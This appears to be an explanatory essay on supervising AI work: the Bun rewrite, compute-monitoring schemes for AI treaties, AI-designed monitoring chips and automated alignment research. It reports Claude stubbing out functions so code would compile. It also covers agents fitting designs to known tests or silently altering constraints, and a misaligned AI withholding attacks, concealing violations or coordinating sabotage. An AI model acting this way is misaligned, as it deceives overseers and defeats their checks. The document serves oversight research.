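At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A careful reader covering 300 lines an hour would need more than four hours to read one minute of that output. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 84 forty-hour weeks to read at that rate. Someone reading ten hours a day would have read about 3% of it in the 11 days, and would probably have missed any given bad line.

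Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but he mainly supervised the process. He checked that the copies of Claude reviewing the code were catching discrepancies, and he changed the instructions when he saw a pattern of bad work. For example, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours.

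This is a sensible defence against diffuse failure, but it is much weaker against a few deliberate changes because the writer and the reviewers were copies of the same model. Human reviewers seem wary of AI-written rewrites like this one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which AI authorship made reviewers less willing to accept a change without further explanation, and the drop was largest for rewrites meant to preserve behaviour.

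Rust makes the task smaller. About 27,000 lines of the new Bun are in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler's guarantees do not fully apply. One person could read those lines in about 90 hours, but judging them also requires some knowledge of the surrounding code. People could also read all the code if they accept a slower pace. At 300 lines an hour, 50 reviewers could read the Great Refactor's 100 million lines in three to four years. At Bun's rate, the computing for the translation would cost about $31 million, so the proposal's budget might also cover a lot of human review. But many old C libraries lack tests as thorough as Bun's, and writing those tests could take longer than the translation.

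### How far supervision reaches

People can supervise an untrusted model well when it makes small repairs to code with clear tests. The patches in *The History Is the Detector* changed a median of eight lines, few enough for a person to read in full. The usual failure is an incomplete fix, which is tolerable because it mostly just leaves an old flaw open. In *PatchBench*, 95.7% of the patches caused no new memory errors on harmless inputs. The main dangers are false confidence and the rare malicious patch, so important software still needs a human reviewer and a staged release.

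Bulk rewrites are supervised less closely because nobody reads most of the code before it goes into use. Bun's results justify using AI for such work, but they don't justify letting a model that might be scheming rewrite an operating system in two weeks. People could merge the work in portions and closely read only the unsafe and security-critical parts, but they would lose much of the speed.

People can supervise an AI best when it must prove that its code meets a short specification they can agree on, as they often can for cryptography and for code that reads untrusted messages. In these cases, how capable the AI can be while remaining under human control depends less on how well people can follow its work than on whether it can affect the world other than through the program and proof it hands over.

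## What a compute-monitoring system consists of and what AI could build

The computing power that trains a leading AI model is much harder to hide or pass on than a program or dataset, which anyone can copy in minutes and store almost anywhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators concentrate on computing power. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. And people can measure the work chips do by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

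An agreement can limit training by counting FLOP. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Four proposals for international agreements would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a limit is only a rough measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing, so the limit has to fall, and smaller groups of chips can then exceed it.

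*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that somebody must monitor any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement. It divides the work into three sub-problems: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. All three matter because a cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations in monitored facilities and 95% of diverted new chips, but only 40% of hidden sites, a careful cheater would build a hidden site and face a 40% risk of being caught.

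### Keeping monitored facilities within the rules

The simplest compute-monitoring system needs no new technology. Inspectors visit a declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras that would show anyone carrying chips out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could do this immediately if they let the inspectors in. But these measures show only that the chips are there, and checking compliance with an agreement about training also requires knowing what the chips are computing.

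To establish that, the operator keeps a log of every job and the chip-hours it used. Meters on the power supply and network cables show whether the chips were about as busy as the log indicates. The operator also saves snapshots of a model during training. A verifier can start from one snapshot, repeat the training that followed on other computers, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot.

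The rest of the work is accounting for how the chips' time was used. Suppose a facility has 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Over a 30-day month, that makes 7.2 million chip-hours available. An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so at 40% of that rate it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. If the verifier can account for 96% of the chip-hours, the remaining 288,000 would be enough for about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than half of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, but three months of such gaps would exceed it.

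These checks are less reliable against an operator who is trying to cheat. According to Ansari, software that classifies jobs by their power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Rerunning a job requires computers that both sides trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

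They also suggest restricting what the chips can do. Engineers could wire chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to anything outside it. A group could still answer users' questions, because sending text requires little data, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Ansari is more doubtful, because newer training methods need far less communication between chips. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents.

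If all else fails, someone can cut the power to the building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider this sub-problem solvable even under a low limit, although they leave aside whether a government would allow it.

### Meters and guarantees in the hardware

Hardware-enabled mechanisms could replace some of the inspectors. These are features of a chip, or of a device attached to it, that report or limit the chip's use. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its designers intended them for debugging, and an owner may be able to interfere with them through the chip's built-in software.

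A stronger design scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip works. If the allowance runs out before a regulator renews the licence, the block disables part of the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari suspects 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against physical attack.

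A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) instead puts a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can count operations, save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it works with. If the enclosure detects that someone is opening it, it erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip. A country could use such a device to prove it had stayed under a limit without handing over the model. Nobody has yet published how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

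How long this would take depends on whether old chips need replacing. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. For on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. The FlexHEG designers acknowledge that early versions may have to compromise on security.

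Protection may not need to be perfect. Ansari compares the aim to nuclear inspection, where tampering only has to leave evidence. A national laboratory could probably open and alter a single chip, but altering thousands one by one would be implausibly expensive. A hidden weakness inserted during design or manufacture is more worrying, because it would be in every chip of that type.

### Bringing new chips under monitoring

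New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could give each chip an ID at the factory and use it to track the chip through testing, packaging and installation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this tracking sufficient today because, in the worst case, governments could halt production at a handful of sites.

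A registry also needs some way to tell whether chips stay where their owners say they are. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a server at a known location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers after a time *t* can be no further away than

*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. An answer within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres. An owner can delay an answer but cannot make it faster than light allows, so a quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves little. Several servers in different places narrow the area down. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then answer for it.

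Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The think tank CSET puts the accuracy of the location estimates at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

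Nvidia already has a tool of this kind. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program that runs on customers' servers and sends data about the chips to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced, without giving a start date, that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use the tool.

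The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, around half a percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite as the worldwide count. Location also does not show who is using a chip, since a company can rent chips in another country over the internet. A US rule restricting such remote access took effect on 19 November.

### Finding hidden chips

Chips that left the factory before anyone began tracking them are the hardest to monitor. Epoch AI has located the facilities housing about 15% of the 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, though a chip without an identified owner is not necessarily hidden.

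Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. The training times in the table below assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second.

| H100s at one site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 9–10 months |
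| 10,000 | 10 MW | The same, unusual for so small a building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rooftop or ground units, as at a hospital | 1 month | 9–10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning; fits in a shipping container | 9–10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 MW. That may be good enough if the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, because a single site small enough to escape notice would need years to exceed it. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a site that looks like a hospital from above could exceed it in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing needed for a violation falls, detecting hidden chips is the first sub-problem to become unmanageable. One proposal they review would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, and a group barely over that threshold is far too small for satellites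 to recognise.

Electricity records do not help much with small sites. A utility company can see a 10 MW load, but the load resembles that of a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, and millions of ordinary businesses draw about 0.1 MW.

The 10 MW figure comes from one study of an image classifier. The classifier found every facility above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, so the true limit could be lower. Intelligence agencies may also do better than published research. But the study tested data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

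Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, hidden stocks stop growing, and people have to search for them only once. But better training methods would make the hidden chips more dangerous each year, and several small sites might train a model together.

### Six layers of verification

No single device has to do all of this. In a working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

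- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by national agencies.

Six independent layers that each caught half of all violations would together catch about 98%. But the three technical layers need much more research, and at present a determined state could probably get around them. With the same success rate, the other three would catch 87.5%, and even this is optimistic because a hidden project with a few loyal employees could evade both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

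Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy of 20 mechanisms reaches similar conclusions about the technology. Cloud companies' billing records, export controls and physical inspections are usable now. Chip registries and software location checks need some engineering. On-chip metering, FlexHEG and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained are still at the research stage, and they are among the mechanisms an international treaty would most need. A scheme in which several governments must jointly approve each large training run is still speculative.

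### Law and diplomacy at the end of 2026

The US Chip Security Act addresses one narrow part of the problem, the smuggling of exported chips. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require manufacturers to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. The Commerce Department would have a year to require some security mechanism and could choose inspections, location signals or another method.

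Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act provides for "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can return the chips before it.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its 30 November announcement makes it hard to argue that basic tracking is infeasible.

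Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was necessary agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though it had not as of early December. The Act would help establish where exported chips are, but it would not limit what anybody computes with them.

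Such limits would need agreement between rivals, above all the United States and China. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's stated aims for the November talks: preventing misunderstandings, sharing methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and warning each other of serious incidents. The list does not include inspecting chips or data centres.

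After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Yet Trump told the summit there that his government would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" (quoted in The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

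The two countries are talking, but not about anything close to mutual inspection. That could change quickly after a serious accident. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, which led rival powers to cooperate on arms control.

### What AI could build

AI could speed up much of the intellectual work on monitoring but little of the physical or political work.

| Component | What AI could contribute | What people and states must supply |
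|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Review of footage | Inspectors and permission to enter |
| Power and network measurement | Software that predicts the readings a declared job should produce | Meters and their installation |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Protocol design, tests for forged logs | Computers that both sides trust |
| Registries and location checks | Software, analysis of trade records | Cooperation from chip makers, a network of servers |
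| On-chip metering | Circuit and firmware design, security testing | Factories, and years for new chips to replace old ones |
| FlexHEG | The same, plus testing of the rules the device enforces | Sealed enclosures and their installation |
| Search for hidden sites | Analysis of satellite images, permits and sales records | Satellites, informants and a response to any site found |

The AI capability needed varies by task. Writing the software for a registry or a location check is ordinary programming, with results that people can test, and current models can do much of it. Image analysis needs only a narrow model with no ability to plan or act. The harder problems are open research questions, such as how to tell from network traffic whether a group of chips ran only the job its owner declared. Current models can probably help experts with these questions but not replace the experts.

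Security testing needs the most dangerous skill, because the AI has to attack the device as a hostile government would. As in the search for software flaws, the AI can work in isolation, but a misaligned one might not report the best attack it finds. Rival governments are an unusually strong check on this, since each has reason to examine the other's designs with its own experts and tools. Both might still miss a weakness that favours neither country but that an AI could later use to hide its own computing.

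People can therefore supervise most of this work without giving the AI much autonomy. The AI can submit designs, programs and lists of suspicious buildings, and people can check them before anyone relies on them. To test the image analysis, people can include sites they already know about and count how many the AI misses. Circuit designs need the closest scrutiny because factories would reproduce any hidden flaw.

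Once the system is built, an AI running it would have power over much of the world's computing if it could withhold licences or shut down chips, and it could conceal a violation if it decided which alarms to pass on. The system does not need an AI to have either power, because people can investigate alarms themselves and several governments can jointly hold the keys to any shut-off.

The difference AI labour would make is harder to judge. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often substitute for advanced technology. If governments were willing to admit inspectors, they could begin large parts of the system now with little help from AI, and better devices would be useless if governments refused all monitoring.

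AI would help most between these extremes, where a government might accept monitoring that did not expose its models or military secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that reliable checks on what chips are doing would make agreement more likely, because permitted work could continue at a lower cost. Ansari thinks better engineering cannot remove the political objections, particularly to letting another country disable one's chips. A device that protects secrets would answer one of the main objections to inspection, but governments would still have to agree who controls the device and what happens when it detects a violation.

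## Monitoring hardware designed by AI

An on-chip meter or a sealed monitoring device would need new chips, and AI agents can now do much of the work of designing chips. But they have mostly designed ordinary processors and accelerators. Monitoring chips would also have to withstand attacks by a hostile owner, and two rival governments would have to trust them.

### From specification to finished chip

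Designing and making a chip takes six stages:

1. Engineers write a specification of what the chip must do and how fast.
2. They describe the circuit in code, using a hardware description language such as Verilog.
3. They simulate the circuit on ordinary computers and check its behaviour against the specification.
4. Software turns the code into a layout, a drawing of every component and wire.
5. A factory makes masks, the stencils for printing the circuit, and fabricates the chip. Engineers call the handover to the factory "tape-out".
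6. Engineers test the finished chips.

A leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months to develop, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). By common estimates, more than half of the money is spent checking that the circuit works. *ChipBench* (2026) reports that chip companies employ one to five verification engineers for every design engineer.

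### What AI agents have designed

Krishna, Krishna and Chin work for Verkor, the startup that makes Design Conductor, the agent they tested. Around December 2025, in a test they reported in March 2026, they gave the agent 219 words of requirements for a simple processor, along with manuals and Spike, a simulator of the same type of processor. The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote the circuit code and tested each part. It then ran whole programs on the simulated circuit and compared the results with Spike's. This exposed an error in which the processor carried out instructions it should have skipped after a jump.

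Twelve hours after starting, the agent had a layout for a 1.48 GHz processor, slightly below the required 1.6 GHz. Nobody fabricated the chip, but it would be about as fast as a low-power Intel chip from 2011. The underlying models sometimes misinterpreted circuit code, and one treated fewer lines of code as a way to make the chip faster until the timing tools showed otherwise. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec*, the researchers expect a production-ready chip would still need five to ten human experts.

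In May 2026 Verkor described a much larger project in *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Verkor asked the agent to design an accelerator that compresses the working memory of a language model. In about 80 hours the agent produced a design with 5,129 arithmetic units and fitted it to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits people can reconfigure after manufacture. Verkor tested the complete system only in simulation, with the language model handling 64 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, while real uses can involve tens of thousands.

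*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026), a University of Tokyo study, provides more independent evidence. A person set the goals, suggested directions and approved the work, while AI agents designed and tested a processor. The records for three of the improvements show 11 messages from the person and 115 simulations by the agents. The final processor ran on a real FPGA board and did 12% more work per clock cycle than a leading open-source design, though the two used different memory and software settings.

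The startup Architect Labs has removed people from more of the process. Its accelerator Redwood started from a specification by two human architects and was running on an FPGA in under two weeks. In November the company announced Frostbite, a processor for which people chose only the target programs and the scoring criteria, according to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*. Neither chip has been manufactured. Redwood's claimed performance per watt, 3.4 times that of an Nvidia product, is therefore a projection. On the FPGA, a small version produced text at less than half the speed of the Nvidia product.

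AI has helped design chips that were fabricated, but it played a narrower part or used a different method. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* considers OpenAI's Jalapeño the strongest example. AI helped design and check its arithmetic circuits, and the company reached tape-out in nine months, but people remained responsible for the architecture. Google's AlphaChip arranged blocks on three generations of the company's AI chips but did not design them. An older system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its partners generated a whole processor in five hours, and the finished chip ran Linux. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* compares the chip's speed to an Intel 80486SX from the early 1990s. The system built the circuit from examples of correct behaviour and was not a language-model agent.

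| Design and date of announcement | What people supplied | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences processor (2023) | Examples of inputs and correct outputs | Fabricated, runs Linux |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño (2026) | The architecture and much of the engineering | Fabricated |
| Verkor's processor (March 2026) | 219 words of requirements | Layout |
| Verkor's accelerator (May 2026) | A page of requirements and existing software | Fitted to an FPGA, with system tests in simulation |
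| Architect Labs' Redwood (August 2026) | A specification | Running on an FPGA |
| University of Tokyo processor (October 2026) | Goals, directions and approvals | Running on an FPGA |
| Architect Labs' Frostbite (November 2026) | Target programs and scoring criteria | Layout |

Benchmark results are less impressive, though they predate the newest models. In *ChipBench*, from January, the best system passed 37% of the tasks, compared with 95% on an older, easier test. In June, *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on layout work and found that they understood it much better than they could do it with real tools. Agents can probably design a small, conventional circuit today, but there is less evidence that they can design a large chip that has to work the first time.

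### When the agent writes its own tests

Verkor's agent also designed a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers. It spent most of its effort on testing and generated 918,000 test cases, some random and some chosen because they often cause trouble. Two 32-bit numbers can form 2⁶⁴ different pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the tests covered about

918,000 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁴

of the possibilities, or five in every hundred trillion. At its full speed of 896 million additions a second, the unit would get through as many cases in a millisecond of normal use. Trying every pair would take it about 650 years.

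The tests are still useful for catching honest mistakes, which usually affect many inputs. If all 918,000 tests were random, they would have about a 60% chance of catching a mistake that affects one input pair in a million, but only about a 0.1% chance if it affects one in a billion. Malicious circuitry can survive functional testing, and Hasan, Hasan and colleagues warn in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) that weaknesses present before fabrication can go unnoticed until the chips are in use.

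The source of the expected results also matters. Verkor's agent took the expected sums from NumPy, a widely used mathematical library, just as it had relied on Spike for the processor. This guards against an agent misreading a requirement and repeating the mistake in its test. Redwood has less protection of this kind, because the AI wrote the test environments and the formal proofs as well as the circuit. Architect Labs reports 95% coverage, meaning the tests exercised 95% of the circuit code and the functions on the test plan, but this figure does not show whether anyone independent decided what the right results were.

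Agents can also fit a design to the tests they know about. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that Frostbite's performance per watt was 4.59 times that of a conventional processor overall, 6.02 times on the ten programs the AI had used for tuning, and 3.83 times on the 15 it had not. Such fitting need not involve deception, but it is a good reason to hide some tests from the designer. MLSysBook, an online textbook in progress, warns that design agents might silently alter the constraints they are supposed to meet. People should therefore keep the specification and acceptance tests where the agent cannot edit them.

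### Checks that do not rely on the designer

Formal equivalence checking covers every possible input instead of a sample. Engineers write a plain version of the circuit that they can understand, even if it is slow. A program then treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for any input on which the plain version and the AI's version give different outputs. It either finds one or proves that there is none. For a 32-bit adder, that proof covers all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs. The search can become unmanageable for large circuits, so engineers divide them into parts and check each separately. They can use the same method to confirm that the layout software did not change what the circuit does.

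Agents can design hardware under such a check. In one open project, an agent proposed 73 changes to a processor, and each had to pass a formal check before entering the design. AI Beat's *When the Agent Designs the Chip* reports that the ten changes that got through nearly doubled the processor's benchmark score in under ten hours.

A proof about a circuit, like a proof about software, shows only that the design meets its specification. Architect Labs translates its specifications into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, which the company believes makes it harder for agents to meet a target by exploiting a loophole. But agents also wrote Frostbite's specification, according to IT之家's *美国初创企业公布 AI 自研 CPU 架构 Frostbite*, so even a perfect proof would show only that the AI built what the AI had specified. The Lean code for Frostbite's 31 blocks has more than 800,000 lines, which would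 take one person well over a year to read at 300 lines an hour. People could skip the proof steps, but they would still have to read the part that defines correct behaviour.

Where proof is impractical, it helps to have a second team write tests separately. A team that has never seen the agent's tests is less likely to share the agent's misunderstandings, and it can start before the circuit exists. Krishna and colleagues expect chip companies to move toward writing tests for the whole chip first anyway and giving them to the agent as a target. For a security device, giving the agent only some of these tests would be wiser.

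Publishing the design lets many more people look for flaws. Hasan and colleagues ran an automated AI workflow on an accelerator whose circuit code Nvidia has made public. In simulation, one module forwarded 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. The researchers do not claim that every product using the design is vulnerable, because another part of the chip may check permissions. Publishing a monitoring device's design does little to weaken its security if that security depends on secret keys rather than a secret circuit.

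AI can also search circuit code for deliberate sabotage. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. However, another AI model wrote the malicious examples, following instructions that made them show clear patterns, and about 80% of the modules in the dataset were malicious. A real design might contain one such module or none, and a capable saboteur would try to make it look ordinary. The detector is worth running, but a clean result is weak evidence that a design is free of sabotage.

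Finally, inspectors have to check that the factory made the chip according to the layout. They can remove a chip's layers one by one, photograph each and compare the images with the layout. This destroys the chip, so they can only check a sample. If 1% of the chips differ from the layout, opening 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided inspectors recognise the difference. If a state has altered only 1,000 chips in a million, the same sample gives only a 26% chance, and 1,000 chips could be enough to break a low limit on training. Photographs also can't reveal a mistake or sabotage in the design itself, because the chip would match the layout.

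### No patch, many copies

A software company can send out a repair overnight, but the makers of a faulty chip need a new set of masks, which Krishna and colleagues estimate cost more than $30 million for the most advanced manufacturing process. They then have to fabricate the chip again and get it to every owner, which would take years. If the flaw let owners evade the meter, they would have a strong incentive to keep the old chips.

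Designers can make part of a monitor reprogrammable so that they can correct it later, but anyone who gains control of the updates could then weaken the monitor. It seems better to find mistakes before manufacturing the chip. An FPGA version makes this much easier, since Architect Labs could put a changed Redwood design on one in under 48 hours. Governments could have hostile testing teams attack the FPGA version for months before paying for masks.

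Those tests would need to run for a long time. In the Tokyo project, one version of the processor looked faster in a ten-round test. At round 238 it slowed abruptly, and over 8,000 rounds it took about 10% more clock cycles than the version it was meant to replace. The agents traced this to a predictor that had become stuck in one state. The fault slowed the processor without causing wrong answers, but a meter could also develop a fault that appears only after a long run. A 48-bit counter that records a billion events a second resets to zero after about 78 hours. A one-day test would miss this fault, which would be present in every chip.

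One advantage of copying a design is that the cost of checking it is spread over all the copies. If governments spent $100 million verifying a design for 20 million chips, roughly the number of leading AI chips that now exist, the cost would be $5 per chip. They could therefore afford a level of scrutiny that would make no sense for a software patch.

### A design that rivals can trust

Two rival governments would each need to know that the device does not leak their secrets, does not let the other side shut down their chips, and accurately meters the other side's chips. They would also have to trust the design software, which comes mainly from a few companies such as Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, and a factory that is probably in Taiwan. An AI designer adds another participant whose aims neither government can verify.

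The two governments could reduce the trust required by designing the circuit twice. They would first agree on a short specification. Each would then have its own engineers and AI models write a circuit to meet it, and each would run an equivalence checker on its own computers to compare the two circuits. Hidden behaviour in one circuit would appear as a difference unless the other contained exactly the same behaviour. That could still happen if both sides used models with a shared flaw, or if misaligned models on both sides had coordinated, but sabotaging both designs in the same way is much harder than sabotaging one.

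Equivalence checking compares the logical behaviour of circuits, not their physical properties. Two circuits can give identical answers even though one reveals a secret key through its power consumption. The governments would therefore still need to measure real chips, and each would want to choose at random which ones to open and which to install. They would also have to guard the chips jointly between the factory and the data centre. People have to do this work, and AI would not make it much quicker.

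### A security module or a whole accelerator

How far all this can go depends on the size of the circuit and on whether people can define its correct behaviour. Take a simple meter. Let *a* be the remaining allowance, *w* the amount of work the chip asks to do next, and *L* any extra allowance from a valid licence. The meter permits the work only if *w* ≤ *a*, and then changes the allowance to

*a* − *w* + *L*.

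If the chip refuses the work, *w* counts as zero. The total work the chip has done can therefore never exceed its starting allowance plus everything the regulator has licensed. This is true before the chip has done any work and stays true after each step, so a proof can cover every possible sequence of requests and licences. To complete the proof, the designer must also handle awkward cases, such as a badly designed circuit that subtracts 5 from an allowance of 3, which could wrap around to an enormous allowance.

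The licence check needs cryptography, which also suits proof because published standards define it exactly. Verkor's agent has designed an encryption circuit that follows such a standard. The agent tested the circuit on official examples and about 100,000 random inputs but did not prove it correct. Such testing is reasonable for ordinary engineering, but people should require a proof for a treaty device.

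In the scattered-block scheme that Ansari describes, the security blocks are tiny and would share one design, so people would need to verify that design only once. They would also have to prove that the rest of the chip cannot do work without going through the meter, which could be harder than verifying the meter. A separate monitoring processor beside the AI chip is an intermediate case. It is much more complex than a counter, but if it follows an open instruction set, people already have a public specification and independent simulators to compare it with.

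A whole accelerator is harder to check. When Verkor's agent compared its accelerator with ordinary software, the answers often differed slightly because the hardware rounded numbers differently to save space. The agent had to investigate each difference. Most were acceptable trade-offs, but one came from a real error in the circuit that calculates exponentials. Because there is no exact right answer, a checker has to allow some tolerance, and people have to decide how much. They would have to do this for thousands of arithmetic units and the memory and control circuits around them. Krishna and colleagues already describe human review as the major bottleneck, even though they were not trying to rule out sabotage.

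AI systems that humans can still control could design the digital part of a small security module. Current agents have designed more complicated circuits, and people can check the result without trusting the agent if they write the specification and run the proof checker themselves. The agent can work with design tools on a computer with no outside connection, and it doesn't need to communicate with the factory. Physical protection is less certain. Sensors that detect tampering rely on analogue circuits, which respond to continuous quantities such as voltage. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) shows coding agents taking analogue circuits from design to layout, but it does not show that the circuits would withstand attacks by a national laboratory. People would have to attack finished devices to find out.

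Humans cannot, for now, safely leave the design of an accelerator to an untrusted AI if monitoring depends on the accelerator reporting its own use accurately. There is little need to take that risk, because chip companies can keep designing accelerators with their current mix of engineers and AI tools while an independently verified module does the metering.

If a module is simple enough to prove correct, a small team of engineers can design it without an autonomous agent. AI would probably save more time by writing the proofs and attacking prototypes, though a failed attack by a possibly misaligned AI would be weaker evidence than a proof.

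## Alignment research with measurable targets

Nobody has defined honesty in an AI model as exactly as people can define the correct output of a 32-bit adder, so alignment researchers often work with measurable substitutes. They write test questions that tempt a model to lie, count how often it does, and look for training methods that lower the count. Once such a benchmark exists, a computer can score a new method without human judgment.

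In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call problems with measurable targets "outcome-gradable". These problems suit AI agents because an agent can try many ideas and quickly learn which ones worked. Benchmarks now exist for many common failures, including deception and flattery. Much other alignment research has no reliable score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in such research, flawed human judgement could let an agent's errors pass unnoticed.

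The two main experiments on automating alignment research with measurable targets both come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Anthropic would benefit from a positive result, but the researchers have published their code, which others can check.

### Ten failures and five agents for each

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models with about two to seven billion parameters.

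| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it has internally represented as false |
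| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Changes its output according to a person's demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

The work on each failure went as follows:

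1. Four agents read the research literature and wrote a shared survey.
2. Five other agents, working in parallel, each chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. After an automated check of the code, each agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training.
4. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could read it before their next attempt.

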